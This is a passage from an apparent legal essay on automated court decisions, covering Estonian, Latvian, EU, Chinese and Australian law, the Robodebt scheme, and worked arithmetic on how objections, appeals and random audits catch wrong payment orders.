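Three of the 18 justices disagreed. Jüri Põld, writing for them, understood section 146 to mean that a court must have the last word. He pointed out that other bodies already impose fines for minor offences and that arbitrators decide private disputes. In his view, an official who is not a judge may decide a case if the loser can generally take it to a judge. His interpretation would allow software to make the first decision in far more cases, even Tamm's lawsuit.

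The Supreme Court of Estonia applied the same reasoning to assistant judges in *Constitutional judgment 3-2-1-153-13* (June 2014). Assistant judges resemble judges more than clerks do, since they may not hold another public office. But the government sets their salaries, and the Minister of Justice appoints and disciplines them, so the court did not consider them independent of the executive. The objection applies at least as strongly to software in an information system that the ministry controls, because software runs whatever version somebody installs and, unlike an assistant judge, cannot refuse an improper request from the minister.

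Under the majority's interpretation, a language model therefore could not decide Tamm's lawsuit, because the case requires an assessment of evidence and the model is not a judge. A right of appeal would not change this. The Riigikogu's Code of Civil Procedure also assigns civil cases in the lowest courts to a single judge, but amending the code would not be enough to let a model decide the case unless the constitution changed too.

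The €985 order is harder to classify. Counting the days since service is a computation, but the order also decides what Tamm owes, and the garage can enforce it immediately. The Supreme Court of Estonia had a chance to settle the question in *Constitutional judgment 3-2-1-75-14* (2015). Siiri Seero, who lived in Finland, had sent an objection to a claim for a €950 debt. It reached the court two days late, and an assistant judge ordered her to pay €1,221.91. The Supreme Court's civil chamber doubted both that issuing such orders was administering justice and that an assistant judge could constitutionally issue them.

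The full court dismissed Seero's appeal on other grounds and left both doubts unresolved. It accepted that a payment order is a final decision about a person's property. But it gave weight to the fact that she could have stopped the order by objecting, without having to give reasons. It also gave weight to the fact that an assistant judge who receives an appeal cannot reject it and must pass it to a judge.

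Six justices dissented because Seero had never received a court decision explaining why she had to pay. One of them, Villu Kõve, told parliamentary committees as chief justice in 2026 that issuing a payment order is part of the administration of justice. If a majority took that view, the 2014 reasoning would cast doubt on orders issued by assistant judges and by software. The best defence of the automated order would then be that an undisputed claim leaves nothing to assess. That defence is much weaker for consumer loans, because the court must check whether the lender acted responsibly.

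### The European Convention on Human Rights

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal when their civil rights are at stake. In 2023 Härmand noted that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet dealt with AI in courts. The Court's case law assumes that a tribunal consists of people. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), for example, it required judges to be chosen on merit for their technical competence and moral integrity. It is unclear what moral integrity would mean for a program, although one can test its competence.

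The convention does not require a tribunal at every stage, however. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about doctors disciplined by a professional body, the Strasbourg court allowed a body that does not satisfy Article 6 to decide first, provided that a court with full jurisdiction can then review the decision. Full jurisdiction means power over the relevant questions of both fact and law. A year later, in *Öztürk v. Germany*, the court accepted that authorities may impose traffic fines on the same condition.

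How thorough the review must be depends on the case. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a planning dispute, the Strasbourg court accepted a review largely limited to points of law, because an expert inspector had already established the facts in a fair procedure. A reviewing court would have less reason to defer to the findings of a language model that had never questioned the garage's mechanic, so Tamm would probably need a judge who could hear the witnesses.

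Who makes the first decision also matters. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a judge at a criminal trial had earlier investigated the accused. The Belgian government relied on the cases about disciplinary bodies, but the Strasbourg court refused to relax the requirements for an ordinary court on that basis. It accepted, however, that a higher court can sometimes remedy such a violation.

If an Estonian court let a language model decide Tamm's lawsuit, a right of appeal might not be enough under Article 6. Oddly, the arrangement would have a better chance if the legislature gave the same model to an agency outside the courts and let Tamm take the agency's decision to a judge for a fresh review. It would still have to satisfy the Estonian constitution, and the 2014 judgment left open whether a body outside the courts may administer justice.

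The convention lets people waive their right to a hearing if the waiver is unequivocal and does not conflict with an important public interest. A debtor who reads the proposal for payment and does nothing has arguably waived it. Ozola, the Latvian debtor whose warning went to an old address, has not, because she could not waive a hearing she never knew about. Whether a payment order complies with Article 6 therefore depends more on whether the debtor was served and later has access to a judge than on the use of software.

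The right also applies to small claims. In *Pönkä v. Estonia* (2016), the Strasbourg court found a violation because an Estonian court had decided a small claim without a hearing and had not explained why.

### Orders that cross a border

If Tamm moved to Finland, the garage might want to enforce its order there. EU courts recognise each other's judgments almost automatically. A court can refuse if recognition would be manifestly contrary to public policy, or if the defendant did not take part and did not receive the claim in time to prepare a defence.

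Härmand argues that secret or unexplained use of AI could be a reason for an Estonian court to refuse a foreign judgment. In her view, the court should find out whether AI helped to produce the judgment, and to what extent. This would often be difficult. Even on the Estonian courts' own website, she found no statement that the payment procedure was semi-automated and had to infer it from the description.

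Her argument is strongest where nobody can reconstruct how a court reached its decision. That a court's website does not mention that software counts the days does not show that Tamm had an unfair trial. Courts also rarely refuse recognition on grounds of public policy.

The more direct risk is that another country does not accept the order as a court judgment. Härmand considers an automatically generated Estonian order to be a judgment for this purpose. But in *Pula Parking* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a Croatian notary's enforcement order was not one, because the notary had issued it without first giving the debtor an opportunity to respond. Estonia and Latvia give debtors that opportunity, and their orders come from courts, so those orders are more likely to be accepted as judgments.

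### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the nearest thing to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly serious way. It allows three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that decides.
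2. EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

For decisions based on a contract or consent, the article requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", which could be read as allowing a legislature to omit the right to human intervention.

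The Court of Justice rejected that reading in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). It held that the safeguards in a national law must also include at least human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision. The safeguards must reduce the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

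Latvia's order against Ozola falls under Article 22 because no person assesses the case and the order has legal effects. The statute authorises the order, so its legality depends on the safeguards. Her right to object before the order is issued clearly meets the safeguard requirement, because if she objects, the claim can succeed only before a judge. After the order is issued, her main way to reach a human is to file her own lawsuit, and the Court of Justice might want an easier route.

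Estonia's automation clause raises the same question. In both countries, the GDPR guarantees a way to reach a human only after the decision has been made.

If a national law allowed a language model to decide Tamm's lawsuit, the same exception might cover the decision. Article 22 would protect only Tamm, because the GDPR does not protect companies. The garage would have to rely on the constitution and the convention, which protect both sides. Data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so Tamm would have to raise an Article 22 objection in the proceedings.

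*SCHUFA* may also affect drafts that a judge signs. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender refused her one. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not be able to.

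By analogy, a language model's draft could itself be an automated decision if the judge nearly always adopts the result it proposes. The analogy is imperfect because a judge has to give reasons and answer for the whole judgment, which leaves a smaller gap for the law to close. But if the judge signs drafts without reading them, the reasons come from the software and the gap reopens. Tamm would find it hard to prove that the judge had done this.

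### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. The act also mentions the danger of automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

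Recital 61, part of the act's introductory explanation, states that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". A recital helps interpret a law but does not create a prohibition by itself, and the act's list of banned practices does not include robot judges. The duty of human oversight would still make it hard to let a language model decide Tamm's lawsuit without a judge. If a ministry argued that engineers who monitor the system as a whole provide enough oversight, the recital would count against that argument.

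The same recital exempts purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from judgments. The transcription and anonymisation tools in Estonia's courts would therefore probably not be high-risk. Härmand's statement that *any* AI in the judiciary is high-risk was based on the draft act and is too broad for the final version.

A purely rule-based system probably falls outside the act. Under the act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output, and recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. A program that checks whether 15 days have passed without an objection only executes such a rule. The software behind Ozola's order, as officials describe it, would not count as AI either.

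The act can therefore impose strict duties on a tool that only suggests precedents to a judge, but none on a program that orders thousands of people to pay. This makes some sense, because anyone can inspect the 15-day rule, while a language model's behaviour is much harder to predict. For debtors, the GDPR matters more, since Article 22 covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI.

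### Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar rule. Under Article 24, anyone who uses automated decision-making must ensure that it is transparent and its results are fair. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may ask for an explanation and may refuse a decision made only by automated means.

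Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 24 has no exception for decisions that another law authorises, so the right to refuse is stronger on paper. But a person has to exercise that right, and the article does not specify what should happen then, such as whether a human must take over and by when.

The law applies to state bodies, including courts. It defines automated decision-making as the use of a program to analyse or evaluate a person's behaviour, interests, or financial, health or credit status and then make a decision. A language model that decided whether Wang, the Chinese borrower, had repaid her loan could well fit this definition. A program that only counted the days since service fits less well, because it does not evaluate anything about her.

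At present the right rarely applies in Chinese courts, because the Supreme People's Court forbids AI to decide in place of a judge. If a judge signs a judgment that a language model drafted, the decision is not made *only* by automated means, so Wang could not refuse it under Article 24. She might ask how the draft affected the result, but she would first have to know that a model had drafted the judgment.

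### Arguments over a right to a human judge

These laws are based on the view that a human decision is worth protecting. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He concludes that none of four possible justifications supports a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others.

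Huq argues that machine decisions must be compared with real human decisions. People are often inaccurate, give poor reasons and judge individuals by type. If a machine makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a human leads to more wrong decisions. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which a person could enforce in court if the state used a badly designed or discriminatory system.

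This argument is persuasive for the €985 order, because the official whom software would replace doesn't give Tamm a hearing or individual reasons. He would benefit more from a right to a program that counts the days correctly than from a right to a human decision.

Huq's proposal would be hard to apply in practice to Tamm's lawsuit. Huq is mainly concerned with tools that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. A court can release defendants, see who returns and adjust the tool. After Tamm's lawsuit, nobody finds out whether the mechanic forgot the oil, so there is no later fact to calibrate the judgment against. Comparing the model's decisions with those of judges would only measure how often they agree.

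An argument from dignity does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller similarly thought that adjudication is distinctive because each side can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in its favour. On this view, a correct judgment that ignored Tamm's arguments would still wrong him.

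The argument is compatible with automation if nobody has raised a dispute, provided that Tamm had a real chance to do so. It does not quite establish that the listener must be human, because language models also respond to arguments, although Suttle and Lillis found that much of the effect may come from style. A defender of human judges has to add that respect requires somebody who can understand what losing means to Tamm. I know of no test that could settle this, but it is at least a reason to be cautious with decisions about children or homes.

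Another common argument for human judges is that they can be held accountable. But the guarantees that set judges apart in the 2014 cases make them harder to punish, so that they can rule against a minister or a bank without losing their jobs. A program has no job to lose, so the people who control it would need the same independence as judges.

Compensation is easier to arrange, because the state can pay for a wrong order even if no person made it. According to Härmand, Supreme Court justice Ivo Pilving concluded that Estonia's rules on state liability work well for automated administrative decisions.

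Kendla discusses the exercise of public power in terms of the "monopoly of justice", the principle that only judges within the judiciary may decide cases. This principle protects decisions from outside influence. He thinks AI may be useful in specific cases, but only with strict safeguards for independence and impartiality. The principle gives courts good reason to be wary of a language model that a private company can update at any time, but it is a weaker objection to a short program whose rules parliament has written into law.

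Vaher, an Estonian lawyer and member of the council that helps to administer the country's courts, emphasises that judges do more than apply rules. They may decline to apply an unconstitutional law, strike out a void contract term on their own initiative or steer the parties towards a settlement. He doubts that AI can do this well, because it lacks empathy and tends to give the statistically likely answer.

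Vaher nevertheless expects demand for what he calls surrogate decisions, quick and cheap machine rulings that the parties would accept knowing they might be wrong or unfair. He compares them to a hamburger on the way to the airport, which is better than flying hungry. He considers it a political choice whether courts should offer them or leave them to private services.

His justification depends on both sides choosing the cheaper decision. It applies to the American Arbitration Association's system, which requires both parties to agree, but not to an order for payment, where the creditor chooses the procedure and the debtor may never have heard of it. People can also consent without understanding their choice, as did the Dutch insurance customers who did not realise that they could go to a state court.

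Tang (2025), in *Automated Decision-making*, considers whether advanced machine learning could give AI something like a judge's discretion. She still recommends human oversight and points to the role human judges play in society. If she is right about that role, better software would weaken the argument that human judges are more accurate, but it would not remove the need for them.

### Experiments on perceived fairness

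Experiments can partly show what litigants would accept. Chen and colleagues ran two with a large sample of people in the United States. Participants read short stories about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentence, and rated how fair the procedure was. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand how it was reached.

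Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. A hearing raised the ratings for both, and an interpretable decision narrowed the gap between them. In some comparisons, an AI judge that offered a hearing or an understandable decision was rated as fair as a human judge who did not. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained people's preference for human judges better than the feeling that a human would listen or understand. This suggests that many people would accept AI judges if they believed that the judges were more accurate. The finding counts against the claim that the public already shares the argument from dignity, but it does not refute the argument itself, which concerns how courts ought to treat people. The analysis was exploratory, and participants read about a stranger's case, so they might respond differently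 after losing their own.

Later research on decisions by public authorities had broadly similar results. In settings such as school admissions and policing, people rated fully automated decisions as the least fair and machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest. Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

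A court could use these results to improve its procedure, for instance by telling Ozola in plain words why the software ordered her to pay and how to challenge the order. It could also use them to make a bad procedure look better. If reasons make people trust a decision more, fluent reasons from a language model may make the loser less likely to challenge a wrong decision.

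## How objection and appeal catch wrong decisions

If software orders Ozola to pay for a gym membership she had already cancelled, the court will probably learn of the mistake only if she reports it. A case like hers can reach a person in four ways: an objection before the order, a correction of an obvious error, an appeal limited to stated grounds, and a fresh review. These differ in how much the debtor has to do and in which mistakes they can catch.

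### Four routes to a person

| Route | Who must act, and by when | Cost to the debtor | Does enforcement stop? | What the judge may examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection before the order | The debtor, within two weeks in Germany, 15 days in Estonia or 30 days in Latvia | Little, since no reasons are necessary | There is no order to enforce | Everything, if the creditor goes on to sue |
| Correction of an obvious error | The court or either party; the deadline depends on national law | Little | Usually only once the court has made the correction | Whether the order matches the court's own records |
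| Appeal on stated grounds | The debtor, within 15 days of service in Estonia | Usually a fee, and the work of proving a ground | Only if the court suspends it | Whether one of the grounds applies |
| Fresh review | The debtor, within two weeks of service in Germany or three months of the decision's dispatch in Latvia | A short letter in Germany, a whole lawsuit in Latvia | Only if the court suspends it | The facts and the law anew |

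It is easiest for the debtor to object before the court issues the order, because the creditor then has to sue and prove the claim. After that, the debtor has to start the challenge and may have to pay a fee and find evidence while a bailiff is already enforcing the order.

Correction is the only route that can begin without the debtor or someone acting for the debtor. The Saeima gave Latvian courts the power to make corrections when it automated the warning procedure. In Estonia, according to the European e-Justice Portal, a debtor's legal representative or heir can appeal a payment order within two months of learning of it if the court should have suspended the case but did not know the reason, such as the debtor's death. This helps when an out-of-date register leads the software to treat a dead debtor as alive.

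Kalamees and colleagues report that, under EU law, a court handling a consumer's bankruptcy must be able to check the contract for unfair terms if no court has done so before. This protects some of the people with the largest debts, but only after they have become insolvent.

### How many wrong orders survive

A debtor can get a wrong order corrected only if three things happen in succession. Let *s* be the share of wrongly charged debtors whom the notice reaches, *o* the share of those who object in time, and *c* the share of those whose order the court then corrects. For simplicity, "object" covers every route that a debtor can start, and an order that the court never issues because of an objection counts as corrected. Then

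share of wrong orders corrected = *s* × *o* × *c*.

Take some invented numbers. A court's software produces 10,000 orders, of which 400 are wrong. The notice reaches 80% of the wrongly charged debtors, 30% of those object, and the court corrects 90% of the orders they object to. The number corrected is

400 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 86.

About 314 wrong orders stand, although the court gets nine out of ten right when somebody complains.

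In this example, *o*, the share of recipients who object, matters most. If everyone who received the notice objected, the court would correct 288 wrong orders instead of 86. It would correct 108 if every notice arrived, and 96 if it never rejected a justified objection. Delivery could matter most in a country where most notices went to old addresses. The share of wrong orders corrected cannot exceed the smallest of the three factors, so if only 20% of notices arrived, 80% of wrong orders would stand even if every recipient objected and the court accepted every justified objection.

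Of the 314 debtors whose wrong orders were not corrected, about 80 never received the notice, 224 received it but did not object in time, and about 10 objected without success. An appeal like Estonia's is designed for those who never received the notice, because failed delivery can be a ground for appeal, and is mostly closed to those who missed the deadline. Even if all 80 appealed and won, 234 wrong orders would remain. Germany's second objection is open to both groups because debtors do not have to justify not objecting earlier.

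Timing makes this worse, because many debtors who overlooked a letter will notice when a bailiff freezes their bank account. By then, the easy objection is no longer available in Estonia or Latvia.

### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

In the example, 96 wrongly charged debtors object. If nobody else does, the court can truthfully report that 99% of its orders went unchallenged, although 4% of all its orders were wrong. A better system might issue only 100 wrong orders and deliver every notice, and 96 of the wrongly charged debtors might object. The objection rate would be the same, but the first system makes four times as many errors and leaves 314 of them uncorrected, while the second would leave at most a few if its judges decide well.

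A high objection rate is no easier to interpret, because people who owe the money object too. If *e* is the share of orders that are wrong and *g* the share of correctly charged debtors who object, the overall rate is

*r* = *e* × *s* × *o* + (1 − *e*) × *g*.

The Romanian newspaper that visited Estonia's supposed robot judge in 2019 reported in its headline that people contested 10% of the cases. The figure is weak evidence, and even a reliable 10% would not measure how well objection works. With the invented numbers above, it would mean 1,000 objections, 96 from people the court had wrongly charged and 904 from people who owed the money. But the same total could include all 400 of the wrongly charged people or none of them. The Beijing Internet Court's figure, that 98.3% of cases had no appeal, has the same weakness, and in Chinese small claims the loser cannot appeal at all.

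To find *o*, a court would first have to identify the wrong orders without waiting for complaints. Most statistics on payment orders count petitions and objections, which is not enough to calculate *o*.

### Notices that never arrive

In 2009 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, asked a court to cancel about 100,000 default judgments, many of them over consumer debts. He alleged that a company hired to deliver the court papers had often not delivered them and had filed false statements that it had. The practice was common enough to have a name, "sewer service", because the papers supposedly ended up in the sewer.

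A program that checked those files would have found a statement of service in each, counted the days and issued the judgment. A clerk would probably have done the same. Nothing in the files showed the mistake, and the defendants, who could have pointed it out, did not know they had been sued.

Electronic delivery removes the risk that a messenger will lie about delivering the documents, but it still depends on having the right address. Under Latvia's rule on posted warnings, the debtor bears the risk of an old address. Estonia bans serving a proposal for payment on an individual by public notice. This does more to protect *s*, but it disadvantages creditors who have a good claim against somebody the court cannot find.

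### Why people stay silent

Even people who know about a claim often do nothing. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research organisation, found in 2020 that more than 70% of debt lawsuits ended in a default judgment in the places where it had data. In England and Wales, roughly nine in ten county court judgments are default judgments. Many of these defendants surely owe the money and see no point in replying, so the figures give only an upper limit on how many people stay silent despite having a defence.

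A 2017 survey by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, gives some idea of what lies below that limit. Only about a quarter of people sued by creditors or collectors said they had attended the hearing. More than half of those contacted by a collector said that at least one debt was not theirs, belonged to a relative or was for the wrong amount. People may exaggerate such errors, and the two groups are not the same. Still, more than a few of those who stayed away probably had something to dispute.

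Kalamees and Sein point out that when the Court of Justice of the European Union criticised the Polish rules on objections, it considered that the fee alone could deter a consumer. The court made a legal assessment of risk and did not measure how many people each obstacle deterred.

Even in Estonia, where an objection needs no reasons, debtors may want advice during the 15 days they have to decide whether to object. Merle Saar-Johanson, who chairs the Estonian Chamber of Notaries, told two committees of the Riigikogu in May 2026 that the state no longer offers free legal advice and that its legal aid covers only going to court. She said that many people cannot afford a lawyer or cannot find one outside Tallinn and Tartu, and that a "legal aid robot" was no real alternative. She also said that notaries outside those cities were too overloaded to give time-consuming advice, and she asked for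 higher notary fees.

Better letters can get more people to respond. In a randomised trial in Boston, which James Greiner and Andrea Matthews described in 2015, some people sued over credit card debts received extra mailings with simple instructions and cartoons, and they took part in their cases more often than those who received only the usual court papers. The debts and the courts were the same for both groups, so at least some of the silence came from confusion or dread rather than a considered decision to accept the claim.

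### What happens to an objection

The factor *c* depends on how much the judge may look at and what is in the file. Kalamees and Sein use a made-up Estonian case about a man named Paul, who rents a Tesla for four days at €199 a day. The contract charges a penalty of €100 for exceeding the speed limit by more than 40 km/h, plus €10 for each km/h over the limit. Paul drives at 111 km/h where the limit is 70, so the company wants

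(4 × €199) + €100 + (41 × €10) = €796 + €510 = €1,306.

Kalamees and Sein consider the €510 penalty unreasonably high and the clause invalid, because speeding has no significant consequences for the company. A judge might disagree, since the company has some interest in getting its car back undamaged.

If Paul objects to the €510 within 15 days, the order covers only the rent, and the company has to defend the penalty before a judge. If he doesn't object, the assistant judge handling the petition could notice the clause and refer the case to a judge, but according to Kalamees and Sein, assistant judges rarely use this power. Without a referral, the court orders Paul to pay everything.

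Paul can still appeal on the ground that the claim is clearly unfounded. Kalamees and Sein argue that the court must cancel an order that rests on an invalid standard term. How easily he wins probably depends on how the company presented its claim, which he does not control. If the company copied the penalty clause into its petition, the judge can see the problem at once. If it entered only "contractual penalty, €510", nothing in the file looks wrong. If it had persuaded Paul to sign a statement that he owed €1,306, the clause would be even harder to find. The same mistake can therefore have a high or low *c*.

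A fresh review is better at finding such mistakes, but it is slow. Substantive civil disputes in Harju County Court took an average of 413 days in 2025, according to ERR News' *Case load rises, court delays worsen in Estonia in 2025*. The average for all civil cases in the lowest courts rose for the sixth year in a row, to 129 days. New judges are scarce, since nobody passed the judicial exam in 2024 and only five of 18 candidates did in 2025.

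Delays like these create pressure to limit appeals. In May 2026 Supreme Court justice Ivo Pilving told the Riigikogu committees that the Supreme Court wanted to make it easier for the administrative courts to turn away hopeless appeals. He would have liked the circuit courts to choose which appeals to hear, but said that recent EU case law required courts to give reasons even in hopeless cases. The government's bill also proposed that a single circuit judge, not a panel, decide small claims and disputes over consumer credit. Martin-Johannes Raude of the Estonian Bar Association accepted this for small claims but objected to it for consumer credit, because the bill set no limit on the sum and the outcome could matter far more to the parties than the money involved.

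Filters and single judges are sensible for many appeals, but they save time by giving each appeal less attention. Someone who appeals without a lawyer may have a good case and explain it badly, and a judge looking for hopeless appeals is likely to mistake it for one.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that individual appeals can succeed while the error that caused them continues. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency Centrelink used software to look for people it had overpaid. Centrelink was collecting public debts rather than deciding disputes between two parties as a court does, but the people it charged had to rely on the same kind of review.

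Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only yearly figures, so the software divided them by 26. Suppose Sam earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights he has no work, claims benefits and truthfully reports an income of zero. His yearly income is A$26,000, and the software assumes that he earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, a simplified version of the real rules, it concludes that Centrelink overpaid him

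13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850.

Sam owes nothing. The arithmetic and the tax record are both correct, but an average shows what someone earned in a given fortnight only if their income never changed.

Centrelink had used averages before, but its staff had generally made further enquiries. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the figure, often with payslips from years earlier. If Sam did not reply or could not find the payslips, Centrelink used the average to calculate his debt.

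People who appealed could win. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income alone did not prove a debt. His reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based on averaging. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and no higher court considered the question because the government did not appeal. Centrelink applied each ruling only to that case and went on averaging other people's incomes.

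Madeleine Masterton brought the first Federal Court challenge in early 2019, but the government recalculated her debt as zero before the court could rule. This was a complete success for her, but it prevented a ruling that might have helped everyone else.

Deanna Amato's case finally produced a ruling. Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address, and she learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. It later turned out that the agency had overpaid her by less than two dollars. In November 2019, with the government's agreement, the court declared that the average could not support the debt. By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, the Federal Court found in a 2021 class action.

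The formula leaves out this repetition. If a software fault produces 400 wrong orders a year and objections correct 86, 314 remain uncorrected each year, which adds up to 1,570 after five years. A higher *c* would reduce that total only slightly, but one ruling that made the court repair the program would stop it from growing.

The same thing could happen in Paul's case. If a judge cancels his penalty, the company can put the same clause in its next petition, and the department in Haapsalu will let the clause through unless somebody has told the department about the ruling. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions and that the agency have a system for alerting its senior lawyers to them. For automated payment orders, a court could go further and stop every order that depends on a disputed rule until a judge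 has decided whether the rule is lawful.

### Making it easier to object

A longer deadline helps people who would have objected slightly too late, such as Siiri Seero, the Estonian debtor whose objection arrived two days after the deadline. Under Latvia's 30-day deadline, creditors wait about two weeks longer than under the old rule, which is a short delay compared with the 413 days a disputed case can take in Harju. But a longer deadline doesn't help people who never receive the letter, and some who do receive it will put it aside for a month instead of two weeks.

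A one-click objection would probably help more. The debtor would open a link and choose "I dispute this claim", without setting up an electronic signature or explaining anything. The court would need to confirm who clicked, for example with a code in the letter, and should still accept a reply on paper.

This would also bring more objections from people who owe the money. Suppose one-click objection doubled *o* in the example from 0.3 to 0.6, so that the court corrected about 173 wrong orders instead of 86. Suppose it also doubled the share of correctly charged debtors who object, from 5% to 10%. The court would then receive 96 more objections from wrongly charged people and 480 more from correctly charged debtors. If all 576 became lawsuits, the court would hear more than six extra cases for each additional wrong order corrected.

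Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each case takes. At half an hour each, 576 cases would take 288 hours, or 36 working days for one judge. ERR News reported that Villu Kõve, Estonia's chief justice, described a much faster model after visiting Ireland and Norway. Courts there hear simple cases orally, sometimes in five minutes, and a judge can reportedly handle up to 140 a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than three and a half minutes per case. A judge could learn in that time that Ozola cancelled her membership, but not why Tamm's engine had no oil. A short first hearing could still separate people who only need time to pay from those with a real dispute.

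Enforcement should at least pause when a debtor says the notice never arrived. Otherwise somebody in Amato's position loses the money first and has to get it back. Creditors will reply that a dishonest debtor could use the pause to empty the account. A court can meet both concerns by keeping the disputed sum frozen, except for what the debtor needs to live on, and paying the creditor only after a judge has reviewed the case.

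### Reasons that people can check

Debtors can object sensibly only if they know what the court decided and why. EU law already requires something like this when a court examines a consumer contract. Kalamees and colleagues explain that a court that finds no unfair terms must give at least brief reasons and warn consumers that they will lose the chance to challenge the terms unless they object in time.

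An automated order needs a different explanation because nobody has examined the contract. Ozola's warning could state that the software had checked her name, her address, the sum and the dates, but that nobody had checked whether she owed the money. It could also state that she should object if she had cancelled before the fees fell due.

The most useful reasons to give a person are the assumptions behind the figure. A letter telling Sam that he had "a discrepancy in income" would leave him guessing. "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight" would let him see the mistake easily, because he knows when he was out of work. A rule-based system could state this without a language model, since it already has the numbers it used. Stating the assumptions would do little for Kask, the Estonian borrower, whose penalty was calculated correctly but may have been unfair.

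### Random audits

An audit does not depend on anyone objecting. The court draws orders at random, including those that nobody challenged, and an experienced judge investigates whether each debtor really owed the money. If *n* is the number of orders in the sample and *p* the share that turn out to be wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Suppose the court samples 500 of the 10,000 orders and 4% are wrong. It should find about 20 wrong orders, and the margin is

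1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. With exactly 20 errors in the sample, the court could be fairly confident that between 2.3% and 5.7% of all its orders were wrong, which is 230 to 570 of the 10,000. At half an hour per file, the audit would take about 250 hours, less than the extra lawsuits from one-click objection.

The audit directly corrects only those 20 orders, far fewer than the 86 that objections correct in the example. It is more useful for finding a common cause of the errors. If 15 of the 20 debtors had moved before the warning went out, the court could search for everyone else whose address had changed and write to them again. If one creditor had a few more wrong orders than the others, the court would have reason to draw a second sample from that creditor's claims.

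The auditor has to look beyond the court's file, because the software went wrong by relying on it. The auditor should ask the creditor for the contract and the debtor what happened, and preferably reach a view before seeing the order, since reviewers tend to defer to an existing decision. Some debtors will ignore the auditor too. If 100 of the 500 debtors in the sample don't reply and the auditor finds 16 wrong orders among the other 400, the true number of wrong orders in the sample could be anywhere from 16 to 116, or 3.2% to 23.2%. Counting silence as agreement would repeat the mistake the audit is meant to detect, so the court should spend more on reaching those 100 people before it enlarges the sample.

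An audit can miss rare faults. If a program mishandles one order in 10,000, a sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including a mishandled one. Complaints are a better way to find such faults, provided that someone at the court treats a single strange case as a possible fault in the program and checks who else it affected.

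## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

When a case reaches a judge, the judge may correct the machine's mistake, miss it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

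*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The more accurate the software is, the more careful a reviewer has to be in overruling it. Suppose software drafts 1,000 judgments and 40 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of those but spoils 3% of the 960 right ones, about 29, so the court ends up with 49 wrong judgments instead of 40. If 200 drafts had been wrong, the same reviewer would have corrected 100 and spoiled 24, leaving 124 wrong.

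### Four ways review fails

The reviewer usually sees the machine's answer first. If Wang's judge finds a draft in the file ordering Wang to repay 60,000 yuan, the judge may look for reasons to change that figure instead of working out what she owes. Psychologists call this anchoring, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists it among the biases that experiments have found in professional judges. In a 2006 German experiment, legal professionals set the prosecutor's demand for a fictional shoplifter by rolling dice that were loaded to show 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 gave sentences averaging about five months, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight.

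A reviewer may also lack time, or lack information that the software did not have. Extra time does not make up for missing information, because a judge who sees only the material the software used will often repeat its mistake. For example, a judge could not learn from Ozola's file that she had cancelled her gym membership, however long they spent on it.

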